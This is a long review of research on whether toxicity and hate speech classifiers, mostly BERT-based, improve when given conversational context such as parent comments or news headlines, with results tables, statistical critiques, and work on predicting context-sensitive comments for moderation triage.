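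Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, also question using the name as a feature. Their study of Spanish replies to newspapers' tweets avoided both problems by masking user names and testing on 248 articles absent from the training data. F1 rose from 0.655 to 0.697 when their classifier, which was more modern than Gao and Huang's, received the newspaper's tweet as well as the reply. News context can therefore help with unfamiliar articles, although the Fox News experiment does not establish this.

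### The missing replies

Pavlopoulos and colleagues criticized the Fox News dataset in 2020 because it was small, had only one annotator for most comments, and lacked enough information to reconstruct the discussions. The dataset's page, *fox news comments*, lists the previous and next comment for each entry, but the previous comment is not necessarily the one the entry replies to. *How Hateful are Movies?* (2021) also found 13 duplicates and two empty comments in the dataset, too few to affect the results much.

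The missing links between comments matter because some replies are hateful only in relation to the comment they answer. One reply in the dataset reads "ALL of them are", in answer to a comment that says most feminists are crazy. A classifier could not work out from the article title and user name what the writer was agreeing with. Gao and Huang found that many of the hateful comments the ensemble missed were replies, and they planned to model the links between comments in later work.

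## Classifiers that read the preceding comments

Gao and Huang planned to let their classifiers read the comments that come before a reply, and several other teams tried this from 2019. The classifiers' scores rose by three points or less in most of those teams' experiments and fell in some. This is surprising, because more than half of the comments that people label toxic with or without seeing the conversation are labelled toxic in only one of those conditions.

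Most of these classifiers build on BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018 after training it on 3.3 billion words of text. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens. Researchers add an output layer and fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled comments.

### Three ways to supply the conversation

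The simplest method joins the parent comment and the reply being classified into one text, with a marker between them. BERT can then relate any word in the reply to any word in the parent. In an example from Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the reply "Great argument!" sounds like praise until one reads the parent comment, which calls someone "inherently stupid".

Joining the parent comment to the reply has two weaknesses. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so researchers have to cut long threads. The parent also adds noise, because the label applies only to the reply and the network has to learn from examples that an insult in the parent doesn't count in the same way as one in the reply. Bourgeade, Li and colleagues (2024) call such superfluous tokens "distractors" in *Humans Need Context, What About Machines?*

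A second method encodes the two texts separately. One network turns the context into a list of numbers, another does the same with the target comment, and an output layer combines the two lists. This keeps the target comment distinct from its context. But the first network processes the context without access to the target comment, so its list may omit the detail needed to judge that comment.

How a classifier combines the two lists also matters. Anuchitanukul and colleagues describe a single output layer that only adds the contributions of the two lists, as Gao and Huang's classifiers did. Replacing a harmless parent with a hateful one then shifts the score of every reply in the same direction. If this raises the toxicity score of "I agree", it must also raise the score of "You should be ashamed", even though the second reply is counter speech. Pavlopoulos and colleagues avoided this by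 adding a layer of 128 units before the output, so that the parent's effect could depend on the reply.

Bourgeade and colleagues tried two other designs that keep the context and the target comment separate at first. One uses BART, a network with two halves. The first half reads the context, and the second reads the target comment with access to every word of the context. The other compresses the context into a single list of numbers and inserts that list before the target comment as if it were an extra word.

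The third method encodes each comment in the thread and then runs a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, over the results in order. This keeps the comments distinct but treats the conversation as a single sequence. Anuchitanukul and colleagues note that a tweet may refer to any earlier tweet in its thread, not just the last one. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* points out that deleted tweets also leave gaps, so the tweet before the target may not be the one that provoked it. Anuchitanukul and colleagues also tested a variant that sums the encoded comments, which discards their order.

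### The results at a glance

| Study | Comments | Measure | Target only | With context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues, Perspective | Wikipedia | ROC AUC | 0.793 | 0.819 |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit | Weighted F1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Yu and colleagues, extra training | Reddit | Weighted F1 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | Twitter | F1, toxic class | 0.403 | 0.413 |
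| Pérez and colleagues | Replies to newspapers | F1, hateful class | 0.655 | 0.697 |
| *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* | Mostly Twitter | Average F1, three tasks | 0.816 | 0.820 |

The measures differ between rows, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size.

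### Thirty toxic comments on Wikipedia

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained some classifiers on 10,000 Wikipedia comments labelled by annotators who saw the context, and others on 10,000 different comments labelled by annotators who didn't. They tested all of them on labels made with context. When trained on labels made with context, BERT scored a ROC AUC of 0.735 both with the target comment alone and with the parent comment joined to it, and 0.745 when an LSTM encoded the parent separately. BERT scored highest (0.759) when it was trained on labels made without context and received only the target comment.

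The test could hardly have detected a moderate gain, because only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic. Each training set contained about 90 toxic comments and each test set about 30. For a classifier whose true ROC AUC is 0.80, the ROC AUC measured on one test set of that size has a standard error of about 0.05. The researchers averaged over five random splits, but all five drew on the same 151 toxic comments.

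Two classifiers with far more training did score higher when they also read the parent comment. Perspective's score rose from 0.793 to 0.819, and that of a version of BERT trained on 100,000 comments from news sites rose from 0.781 to 0.817. Neither gain was statistically significant at the strict 1% level the researchers chose.

Neither of these classifiers had learned to use a parent comment. The researchers pasted the parent and the reply together at test time, so the classifiers scored the toxicity of the combined text. A toxic parent raises that score, and toxic replies tend to follow toxic comments, so performance could improve without the classifiers using the parent to interpret the reply. The experiment found no reliable benefit from context, but it was too small to rule one out.

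### Why 0.893 and 0.77 are not comparable

The Trento researchers trained BERT on two versions of the same 8,018 tweets. Its macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 for abusive and harmless tweets) was 0.893 when it received single tweets and learned from labels assigned without context. The score was 0.766 when it also received the preceding tweet and learned from labels assigned with context. Supplying more of the thread made no significant difference.

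The input and the labels both changed, so the gap of about 0.13 doesn't measure the effect of supplying context. To measure that, the researchers would have had to train a classifier on single tweets with the labels that annotators chose after seeing the context, and they didn't. Anuchitanukul et al. and Bourgeade et al. still cite the experiment as one where context failed to help a classifier.

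The labels without context are easier to predict because they mostly follow swearing. The reported correlations between profanity and abuse can be used to estimate roughly how well a plain word list would do. If between 1,200 and 2,000 of the tweets contained a profanity, flagging only those tweets would give an F1 for the abusive class of about 0.81 against the labels without context and about 0.44 against the labels with context. BERT scored 0.826 on the labels without context, which is hardly better than the word list, and 0.572 on the labels with context, which is much better.

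The classifiers can also be compared with the workers who saw only single tweets. Those workers called 1,472 tweets abusive, including 601 of the 800 that workers with context called abusive. That gives them a precision of 0.41, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.53, slightly below BERT's 0.572.

The researchers suspected that BERT might have done worse because the labels with context included fewer abusive tweets. They cut both versions to 800 abusive and 6,456 harmless tweets, but BERT still scored 0.903 on the labels without context and only 0.77 to 0.78 on the labels with context. The number of examples was therefore not the main cause, and the labels with context were still harder to predict from words alone.

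Bourgeade and colleagues later made the missing comparison on the 4,949 tweets they could still retrieve. On the labels with context, their classifier's F1 for the abusive class was 0.58 with the tweet alone, 0.56 with the parent tweet added, and 0.58 with the first tweet of the conversation added instead. Adding context did not improve the score, though the test set contained only about 100 abusive tweets.

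### Three points on Reddit

Yu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, to classify Reddit comments as hate, counter speech or neutral. Giving the model the parent comment along with the reply raised weighted F1 from 0.58 to 0.61. The score for counter speech rose most, from 0.38 to 0.44, which makes sense because a reply is counter speech only if it answers something hateful.

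The researchers then added 2,095 training comments on which annotators had agreed less well, and pretrained the network to tell whether one comment agrees with another or attacks it. With both changes, weighted F1 was 0.64 when the classifier read the parent comment and 0.61 when it read only the reply. The extra training therefore improved the reply-only classifier as much as adding the parent had.

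According to the paper's abstract, networks do significantly better with context, but no reported test shows a significant gain from context alone. The researchers compared each version with the simplest one, which received only the reply and had no extra training. Adding just the parent made no significant difference. The version that scored 0.64 did differ significantly from the simplest one, but it had both the parent and the extra training.

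The test set contained about 713 comments, and adding the parent comment raised the number classified correctly by about 21. Yu and colleagues examined the mistakes that the parent corrected. In 48% of them, the reply alone lacked necessary information, and 19% involved sarcasm or irony. They do not report how many new mistakes the parent caused. If it corrected 60 mistakes and caused 39 new ones, for example, the net gain would still be 21.

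The test set included only comments on which annotators agreed most, which excluded many of the most disputed cases. Even so, the best classifier was right only 64% of the time. Across the whole collection, annotators who saw only the reply gave the same label as those who also saw the parent comment 62% of the time. The two figures cover different sets of comments, but they suggest the classifier was still far from using the parent as people do.

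### The same designs on several collections

Anuchitanukul and colleagues tested three classifier designs that encode context separately from the target comment. They used six collections of tweets, Reddit and Gab comments, and conversations with chatbots or between paid workers. On every collection, the best of the three designs beat a classifier that read only the target comment, by 0.001 to 0.017 in F1. But the best design varied by collection, and the researchers chose it by its test score, which favours context. Across all 18 pairs of design and collection, context helped in 11.

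For the tweets, the paper's text gives a gain of 0.14, but the reported scores are 0.403 and 0.413, a gain of 0.01. The researchers call the gain statistically significant. But they tested whether two classifiers produced different distributions of scores, and a classifier can score comments differently without scoring them more accurately.

Joining the context and target into one text did worse than ignoring the context on all six collections. Truncation, which the researchers blame, can't be the main reason everywhere, because in one collection the joined texts averaged only 42 words, far below BERT's limit, and F1 still fell from 0.661 to 0.614. On Reddit comments, joining lowered F1 from 0.803 to 0.669, but F1 was 0.799 when BERT received the same conversation as a pair of texts with a clear boundary. A more likely problem is that the network could not distinguish the target from its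 context.

On a set of Reddit comments that annotators had all marked as abusive because of their context, adding context raised F1 from 0.562 to 0.681. Because every comment in the set was abusive, false alarms were impossible, and a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 1. The gain came entirely from recall, which rose from 39% to 52%. On the full collection, which includes harmless comments, F1 rose only from 0.511 to 0.525.

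Fakhraei's (2024) master's thesis, *Context-Aware Hate Speech Detection using BERT*, shows a possible cause of such a rise in recall. Fakhraei used the same Reddit collection, the Contextual Abuse Dataset, and gave BERT the comment alone, the comment with its parent, or up to 15 preceding comments.

| Input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| With parent | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
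| Full thread | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

With the full thread, BERT found about 80 more abusive comments and raised about 300 more false alarms. A moderator could get a similar trade-off by lowering the first classifier's threshold for flagging. Fakhraei's error analysis includes a category for confusion caused by the context.

Bourgeade and colleagues compared joined texts with their two other designs on English data and on 5,357 French tweets about immigration. The table gives the F1 for the abusive class when the context was the parent comment.

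| Collection | Target only | Joined | BART | Context inserted as a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Reddit comments from Yu and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| English tweets | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| French tweets, hate speech | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| French tweets, stereotypes | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.43 |

No design was best in every test. The rise from 0.13 to 0.64 on French hate speech is weak evidence that context helps, because the classifier that scored 0.13 had barely learned the task. Only 409 of the French tweets were hateful, and with so few examples, training often failed. BART's training failed when the context was the parent tweet, but BART scored 0.60 when the context was the first tweet of the conversation.

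The designs also start from different pre-trained networks, and the researchers report no scores without context for BART or the last design. Part of any difference between the columns may therefore come from the network. The researchers conclude that joining texts is a poor method and that distractors may be the reason. If surplus words were the problem, one would expect a classifier's predictions to correlate with the length of the context, but they found no such correlation.

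### A clearer gain from newspaper headlines

Pérez and colleagues provide the best evidence that a classifier can use context. Their 56,869 comments are direct replies to tweets from five Argentine newspapers, so the context is short and every comment responds to it. They used BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, which they first trained on about five million other replies. They then trained each version of the classifier ten times. Adding the newspaper's tweet raised precision from 0.718 to 0.748 and recall from 0.602 to 0.653, so the classifier was not just flagging more comments. The gain in F1 was about ten times the usual variation between runs.

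F1 for hateful comments rose by 4.2 points, and macro F1 rose by 2.4 points, from 0.798 to 0.822. The abstract mistakenly reports the 4.2-point gain as macro F1.

The newspaper's tweet helped more when the classifier also had to name the group under attack and recognize calls for action. Average F1 across these nine labels rose from 0.551 to 0.613. It rose by 17 points for hatred of criminals and 12 for hatred of LGBTI people, but by less than three for insults about appearance. One user wrote "this is great, an example to others" under a report that neighbours had beaten a suspected car thief to death. Nobody could recognize that comment as hateful without the report.

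Context also removed false alarms. Someone wrote "He is not a man. He's a jerk" about a man who had claimed to have explosives outside the Chinese embassy. Without the headline, the classifier misread this as an attack on a transgender person.

Some of the gain on individual groups may simply come from the classifier using the headline to predict who the hate is directed at, without interpreting the reply differently. If the headline is about a robbery, for example, any hate in the replies is probably directed at criminals. The headline can therefore help even when the reply is obviously hateful.

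Adding the text of the article to the newspaper's tweet lowered F1 from 0.697 to 0.681. The researchers had to cut long articles to 512 tokens, but the input still included the tweet, so the article must have added more noise than information. They suggest that many users comment after reading only the headline. If so, the article would not be part of the context in which those users wrote.

### Agreement with a comment the classifier cannot see

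*Joint Detection* (November 2026) tested four newer networks on 7,388 pairs of parent comments and replies in English and Danish. Each network had to detect hate speech and constructive speech, and judge whether the reply agreed with its parent. Adding the parent to the reply raised the best network's average F1 from 81.6% to 82.0%. Two others gained 0.3 points each, but the fourth lost two points, so context slightly lowered the average across all four. Truncation probably didn't cause the drop, since the combined texts averaged 84 tokens.

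For hate speech, the best network had a weighted F1 of 0.86 with or without the parent comment. Even for agreement, which by definition depends on the parent, the best network's F1 rose only from 0.71 with the reply alone to 0.72 with both comments.

The gain may have been small partly because replies often show on their own whether they agree with the parent comment. A reply that begins "Exactly" or "That's nonsense" can be classified without the parent. But many replies don't show this, and a network that made good use of both comments should have gained more than one point. Inconsistent labels may also have limited the gain, since Krippendorff's alpha for agreement in the English tweets was only 0.50.

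### Are context-dependent comments too rare?

Pavlopoulos and colleagues give what is now the usual explanation for such results. Context changed only 5.2% of the labels in their small Wikipedia sample. They argue that a classifier therefore has few examples from which to learn how context works, and that its test score suffers little if it never learns this.

The second half of this argument does not hold for ROC AUC, because that measure compares toxic comments with harmless ones. What matters is how many of the toxic comments depend on context. In the sample of 250, readers of the conversation called 16 comments toxic, and only seven of these had looked toxic alone. Imagine a classifier that reproduces the labels without context exactly. It would rank those seven above nearly all of the 234 harmless comments. The other nine would tie with nearly all of them, and a tie counts as half a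 success:

ROC AUC = (7 × 0.99 + 9 × 0.49) / 16 = 0.71.

A classifier that used context perfectly would score 1. The true room for improvement is smaller than this suggests, because some of the nine changes were due to chance and a real classifier's scores can separate comments that share a label. Still, context could have raised the score by much more than the two or three points Perspective gained.

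Classifiers also gained little from context in collections with many context-dependent comments, which counts against rarity as the explanation for small gains. On Reddit, 38% of labels changed with context, and F1 rose by three points. Anuchitanukul and colleagues deliberately included many tweets whose label had changed in their test set. These appear to make up 395 of the 956 test tweets, or 41%, and F1 rose by one point overall. On those 395 alone, it rose from 0.194 to 0.220, still below the 0.28 that flagging all of them would have scored.

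The first half of the argument is more plausible, because a classifier can't learn much about context from 90 toxic comments, whereas Pérez and colleagues had more than 5,000 hateful replies for training. But having many toxic examples doesn't guarantee that context will help much. One collection of conversations with chatbots had 69,274 training examples, 39% of them toxic, and context raised F1 by only 0.017.

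Anuchitanukul and colleagues tried to supply the missing examples by using the language model GPT-2 to write toxic contexts for harmless tweets and labelling the results toxic. Adding these to the training data raised F1 from 0.413 to 0.425 on all test tweets and from 0.220 to 0.264 on tweets whose label changed. Training only on artificial examples, many of them obscene tweets labelled harmless, raised F1 on the changed tweets to 0.449 but lowered it on all tweets to 0.237. The classifier had probably learned to treat swearing as a sign that a tweet was harmless, which is usually right for the changed tweets and usually wrong for the rest.

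### Noisy labels, weak networks or the wrong context

Errors in the test labels make any real gain look smaller. If a share *e* of labels in a two-class test is wrong at random, a true gain in accuracy of *g* appears as

g × (1 − 2e).

With 15% of test labels wrong at random, a ten-point gain would appear as seven, so such errors could hide only part of a large gain. Errors in the training labels may do more harm, because a classifier can't separate label changes caused by context from those that occurred by chance. But when Anuchitanukul and colleagues removed 155 tweets with arbitrary labels and corrected 106 others, context still added only 0.01. The corrections rest on one reader's judgement, so this is weak evidence that label errors weren't hiding a larger gain.

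The networks were too weak in some experiments. The LSTM that Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained had a ROC AUC of about 0.56 without context, barely better than guessing, so its failure to use the parent comment is little evidence about whether context helps. In the models that Anuchitanukul and colleagues designed, the parent's effect could not depend on the reply. Newer networks gained no more from context in *Joint Detection*, although they too are much smaller than the large language models that researchers now prompt to judge comments.

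Several results suggest that researchers often supplied the wrong context. According to Bourgeade and colleagues, Markov and Daelemans found in 2022 that the original post and earlier comments that annotators had picked out as relevant helped a classifier detect hate speech on Facebook, but the directly preceding comment did not. In the French tweets, hate speech tended to respond to the parent tweet, while stereotypes often referred to the tweet that opened the conversation. The newspaper tweets in Argentina may have worked well as context because every reply was about them.

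Too little training data and irrelevant context together explain the evidence better than rarity in the test set does. None of the experiments cleanly separates these explanations, because the datasets differ in size, label quality and type of context at once.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

A test set of matched pairs, like the one Zhou and colleagues built from invented settings, would rule out rarity as an explanation. Each reply would appear under one parent comment that makes it toxic and another that makes it harmless, so a classifier that had learned to treat swearing as harmless would do no better than one that ignored the parent. Researchers would have to search for or write many of the pairs.

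A second group of annotators could label the same comments with the same context to measure noise in the labels. If the two groups agreed with each other no more than the classifier agreed with them, label noise would be limiting the classifier's score. If they agreed with each other much more, the classifier would have room to improve.

Annotators could also mark the earlier comment they needed to understand the reply. Researchers would then give one classifier only that comment, another the parent, and a third the whole thread. If the first did much better than the others, irrelevant context would be the main problem. Annotators of the Contextual Abuse Dataset have already done part of this work by recording which comments needed context and highlighting the passages behind their decisions.

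If even the right comment didn't help, the remaining possible causes would be the network and the amount of training data. Researchers could test these by training the same network on 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 context-dependent examples. If the score kept rising, that would suggest a shortage of examples. If it levelled off well below the agreement between annotators, that would suggest a problem with the network. They could also test each version with the parent comments replaced by comments from unrelated conversations. If the score stayed the same, the classifier would not have been using the parent comment's content.

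## Predicting which comments depend on context

Classifiers may have too few context-dependent comments to learn from, and labelling comments at random is a slow way to find more. In August 2021, Xenos and colleagues proposed a task called context sensitivity estimation, in which a model predicts δ for a comment. Researchers could then label the comments with the highest predictions, and moderators could open the parent comment only where it is likely to matter. A longer study that November also tested how well such a model finds context-sensitive comments. The study later appeared in *First Monday* as *Toxicity detection sensitive to conversational context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2022).

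### When the parent comment reduced Perspective's error

The proposal grew out of a test of Perspective on the 10,000 news comments that people had judged with and without the parent comment. Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on each comment alone, then with its parent joined to it. They measured the error as the average distance between Perspective's score and the share of annotators who called the comment toxic with context. Across all the comments, adding the parent made no visible difference to the error. Among comments with |δ| of at least 0.2, the error was clearly smaller with the parent. But the error grew as the researchers restricted the test to more context-sensitive comments, whether or not Perspective received the parent.

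That growth was almost inevitable, because Perspective was trained on labels made without context. If it reproduced such labels perfectly, its error on every comment would equal |δ|. For example, the reply that accuses someone of bigotry would score 0.7, but its toxic share with context was zero, so the error would be 0.7, the same as the comment's δ.

The benefit of adding the parent is harder to interpret. When the toxic share changed with context, it fell in 72% of cases, so the right score for a context-sensitive comment was usually lower than the comment would merit on its own. Adding a harmless parent to a harsh reply dilutes the harsh words, which may lower Perspective's score whatever the parent is about. The researchers tried artificial parent comments, both toxic and harmless, but report only that the error still rose with sensitivity, not whether an unrelated parent reduced the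 error as much as the real one. Few teams could check this now because, according to Yue, Perspective stopped admitting new users in February 2026.

To select the comments with |δ| of at least 0.2, the researchers needed labels with and without context. A platform has neither kind of label for a new comment, so it would have to predict δ.

### Four models that read only the target comment

Xenos and colleagues trained four models on 80% of the comments, kept 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 10%, averaging the results over three random splits. Linear regression, support vector regression and a random forest received word counts that gave more weight to words found in few comments. The fourth model was BERT, with an added layer of 128 units and a single output for δ. None of the models received the parent comment.

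The researchers also turned δ into a yes-or-no label. A comment counts as context-sensitive if δ is greater than

t = SE(without context) + SE(with context),

where SE is the standard error of each group's toxic share. For a share *s* among *n* annotators, this is about √(s(1 − s)/n). If four of ten people call a comment toxic alone and one of five does with its parent, the standard errors are 0.15 and 0.18. The threshold is then 0.33, so a δ of 0.2 is too small to count. For the reply about bigotry, the threshold is only 0.14, far below its δ of 0.7.

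| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Precision-recall area | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average δ | 0.023 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.500 |
| Random guesses | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.500 |
| Linear regression | 0.021 | 0.110 | 0.301 | 0.717 |
| Support vector regression | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.287 | 0.716 |
| Random forest | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.216 | 0.597 |
| BERT | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.420 | 0.805 |

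The area under the precision-recall curve is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. For a model that cannot distinguish context-sensitive comments from others, it equals the share of comments that are context-sensitive, which was therefore about 13%. BERT's area was more than three times as large.

BERT was less successful at predicting the size of δ. Its squared error was about four fifths of the error from always predicting the average, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variance in δ. Its mean absolute error was no better than that of a program that always predicts zero. The reported figures imply that such a program would have an error of roughly 0.09, which is low because δ is exactly zero for two thirds of the comments.

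Noise in δ limits how well any model can do. If every annotator had a 5% chance of calling any comment toxic in either condition, with four raters in one and five in the other, chance alone would give δ a variance of

0.05 × 0.95 × (1/4 + 1/5) = 0.021,

nearly as much as the real data contain. BERT may therefore have predicted much of what was predictable.

Noise also affects the yes-or-no labels, because the threshold is low. It is the sum of the two shares' standard errors, which is only 1 to 1.4 times the standard error of their difference, while researchers commonly require about twice that error. If one of ten people calls a comment toxic alone and none of five does with its parent, δ is 0.1 and the threshold 0.095, so a single vote is enough to label the comment context-sensitive. If every annotator had a 10% chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without its parent, the comment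 would still cross the threshold 38% of the time. A common variant of the standard error formula, which divides by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, lowers that figure to 16%. Xenos and colleagues do not specify which they used.

### How a comment can show that it needs context

The researchers also gave the models the parent comment, but the predictions did not improve. They suggest that people can often tell from a comment alone that it depends on context, and give the reply "NO!!" as an example. If so, annotators could mark context-sensitive comments without reading the parent, which would save money. But readers can tell only that "NO!!" responds to something, and they may be sure it is not toxic without knowing what that was.

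The definition of δ suggests another reason why the parent did not help. For a given target comment and parent, the expected value is

E[δ | target, parent] = E[toxic share without context | target] − E[toxic share with context | target, parent].

The parent comment affects only the second term, since the original raters never saw it. That term was usually close to zero, because the annotators who saw the parent called very few comments toxic. Most of the variation in δ therefore comes from how toxic a comment looks on its own, which a model can predict from the comment's words. Even linear regression on word counts reached a ROC AUC of 0.717.

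BERT may therefore have worked largely as an ordinary toxicity classifier. In one comment it selected, the writer asks whether a petrol station worker could refuse to pump petrol for a gay man. Without context, 60% of raters called it toxic. Nobody did after reading the parent comment, which argues that baking a cake is artistic expression and selling petrol is not. The writer is testing that argument, but on its own the reply can look like support for turning gay customers away. Four of the six selected comments that the researchers print mention gay people. The researchers chose which examples to print, so this is only a hint that BERT associated mentions of gay people with a high δ.

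These results could mean that BERT recognizes comments that need context, or that it recognizes harsh-looking comments that a more lenient group of annotators later excused. A direct check would be to rank the same comments by an ordinary toxicity score and count how many context-sensitive ones appear near the top, but the researchers report no such comparison.

### Searching two million comments

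Xenos and colleagues tested whether predictions could help build better datasets. They used BERT to search the archive of two million news comments, leaving out the 10,000 already labelled with context. They took the 250 comments with the highest predicted δ and another 250 at random. New annotators saw the parent comment when judging each comment in both sets, and the labels without context came from the archive.

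Of the 250 selected comments, 99 (39.6%) were context-sensitive by the threshold, compared with 43 (17.2%) of the random ones. Chance in sampling is very unlikely to explain this difference of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 15 to 30). A change in annotators could still explain it, because lenient annotators would produce the largest values of δ for comments that look toxic without context.

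The annotators also said whether the parent comment had helped them judge the target, and the original raters' standards could not affect this answer. A majority said yes more often for the selected comments than for the random ones (p = 0.05). Someone can find a parent comment helpful without changing their verdict, but a moderator who is unsure also benefits from reassurance.

The 250 comments came from the very top of the ranking, about one in 8,000, yet only 39.6% of them were context-sensitive. That is slightly below BERT's average precision in the earlier test, although precision should normally be higher at the top of a ranking. One possible reason is that many comments with extreme predictions are openly abusive, and people call those toxic with or without seeing the parent comment.

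### What a moderator gains from 250 look-ups

Suppose a moderator has time to open the parents of 250 comments. At the rates in this test, choosing the comments at random would turn up 43 that are context-sensitive. Choosing those with the highest predicted context sensitivity would turn up 99, though the other 151 would not be context-sensitive. The moderator would need about 576 random look-ups to find 99.

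A high δ means a comment looks more toxic alone than in its conversation, so these look-ups would mainly protect harmless comments from removal and would do little to uncover abuse that is only apparent in context.

The 99 finds are not enough to work out how many context-sensitive comments the moderator misses, because that also depends on how many are among the unopened comments. If 17.2% of the whole archive is context-sensitive, it contains about 344,000 such comments, and the moderator has found fewer than one in 3,000. At the same rate, a forum with only 1,000 comments would have 172, and 99 finds would be more than half. But the moderator would then be opening a quarter of all comments instead of a tiny, extreme fraction, so the yield could be quite different.

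A rough estimate for the small forum assumes that 130 of its 1,000 comments are context-sensitive, the same share as in the test data, and that BERT's predictions for these comments and for the rest follow two bell curves of equal width. With BERT's ROC AUC of 0.805, the 250 highest predictions would then include about 83 of the 130. Looking up 250 random comments would find about 33.

A moderator could estimate how many context-sensitive comments the predictions miss by also checking the context of some lower-ranked comments at random. Suppose the moderator checks the 200 comments with the highest predictions and a random 50 of the rest. If four of those 50 prove context-sensitive, then about 8% of the unchecked comments probably are too, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

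Threadsafe, a method from Yue, uses the same principle to estimate how toxicity varies with a comment's place in a conversation. An AI model's scores influence which comments people label, but each comment's chance of selection is known, so the estimates are unbiased even if the scores are poor.

### Training a model on its own predictions

Labels with and without context are expensive, so Xenos and colleagues also tried to improve BERT without collecting more. In their procedure, one model (the teacher) labels new training examples for another (the student):

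1. Train the teacher on the comments that people have labelled.
2. Use it to predict δ for 20,000 other comments from the archive.
3. Move the 1,000 comments with the highest predictions into the training data, with the predictions as their labels.
4. Train the student, a fresh copy of the same BERT model, on the enlarged data.
5. Test the student on the same test comments as before.
6. Make the student the new teacher and return to step 2.

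The researchers ran five cycles, which added 5,000 comments in total. The squared error fell from the first cycle onwards, but only slightly after the fourth. It fell less when they added all 5,000 comments at once or when they picked the new comments at random.

Nobody judged the added comments, so they contain no new evidence of how people respond to context. The student probably improved because it trained on more comments resembling those with a high δ, which are scarce in the original data. It also learned the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher overestimated δ for comments that mention gay people, for example, step 3 would select many of them, and the student would train on the inflated values as if they were correct.

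The researchers report only the squared error for the students, and they searched the archive with the original model, so it is unknown whether the last student would have found more than 99 context-sensitive comments.

They also left it to future work to train a toxicity classifier on data enriched in this way. Such data would contain many comments that look toxic but were judged harmless in context, and a classifier might learn from them to label harsh language as harmless regardless of context. A similar problem probably explains why a classifier that Anuchitanukul and colleagues trained only on artificial examples did much worse on ordinary tweets. Mixing the selected comments with a random sample would reduce this risk.

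### Comments that turn toxic only in context

The yes-or-no label marks comments as context-sensitive only if they seem less toxic in context. The reply that calls Chuckie a tattle tale seems more toxic in context, so it counts as not context-sensitive, even though its δ of −0.434 is one of the clearer effects of context in the data. A perfect predictor of δ would rank it near the bottom, so a moderator working down from the top would open its parent comment near the end.

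On the news sites, only a minority of the context-sensitive comments seemed more toxic in context. But such comments account for more than half of the label changes on Wikipedia and more than half of the moves into or out of hate on Reddit. A moderator using this predictor on those sites would be looking for the less common kind of change.

Ranking comments by the size of the predicted δ, whether positive or negative, would not solve the problem, because a model that receives only the target comment can at best predict the average δ over all the conversations in which the text might occur. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CST*, give the example of "I agree.", which can support removing someone from a group or support a person who objects to the removal. If one "I agree." in 100 endorses something vile and has a δ of −0.8, and context makes no difference to the other 99, the best prediction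 is −0.008, which is too small to prompt a moderator to open the parent comment.

BERT's search did return some comments that annotators judged more toxic in context. One asks what the previous remark has to do with the rape and abuse of children in residential schools. When it was shown alone, 30% of annotators called it toxic, compared with 60% when it was shown as a reply to a sarcastic comment about an apology by the Canadian prime minister. BERT may have selected it because it mentions rape and abuse, which a blandly worded endorsement of abuse would not.

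A predictor would need the parent comment to find bland endorsements. This is practical because the aim is to save moderators' time, and software can process every parent with little computation. One simple rule would be to send a moderator the harmless-looking replies to comments that a classifier scores as toxic. Yue found that toxic replies are more common beneath toxic comments. But the rule would also select a lot of counter speech, which the moderator would have to recognize.

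### Triage since 2021

Later researchers seem to have adopted the dataset and the general idea of triage more than the prediction of δ. CST, a system that Wang and colleagues presented in November 2026, ranks whole discussions by risk, groups related messages within each one and shows moderators a few messages from each group in turn. Every message links to its place in the thread, so the system does not have to predict which messages need context.

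In Chinese discussions from the social network Weibo, choosing messages across groups found up to 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful messages than choosing the same number by risk alone. In a user study, reviewers needed at least 27% less time with the grouped messages than with a reference display, and at least 94.7% of their decisions were correct.

CST still calculates a message's risk from its own text, so a reply of "I agree" that endorses an exclusion would get a low score. But the system can group such a short reply with its parent message, and it uses differences between replies and their parents to rank discussions. A moderator who opens the parent from the list can then find the reply beneath it.

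## Large language models as judges of text in context

Fine-tuned classifiers have to learn from labelled examples how a conversation changes a comment's meaning, and few datasets contain enough of them. A large language model can instead follow written instructions about which text to judge and which to treat only as context. It can also read threads far longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. But in experiments from 2025 and 2026, these large models still often responded to context differently from people. Small trained classifiers also remain competitive. In November 2026, the classifiers in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* clearly outperformed Jev, a general model built for fast text classification, particularly in Danish.

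### Background written by a language model

Some comments depend on knowledge that appears nowhere in the conversation. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to supply it. They asked Gemini for objective background on each post, including the people and events it mentions and any implied meaning. The prompt did not mention hate speech, so that Gemini would be less likely to indicate whether the post was hateful. The background averaged 78 tokens, compared with 17 for the posts.

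A small trained classifier then judged each post together with its background. SBERT, a relative of BERT, converted the texts into lists of 768 numbers for the classifier. The researchers tried three methods already used for parent comments: appending the background to the post, encoding the two separately, and inserting the encoded background as if it were an extra word. In a fourth method, Gemini rewrote the post to include the background.

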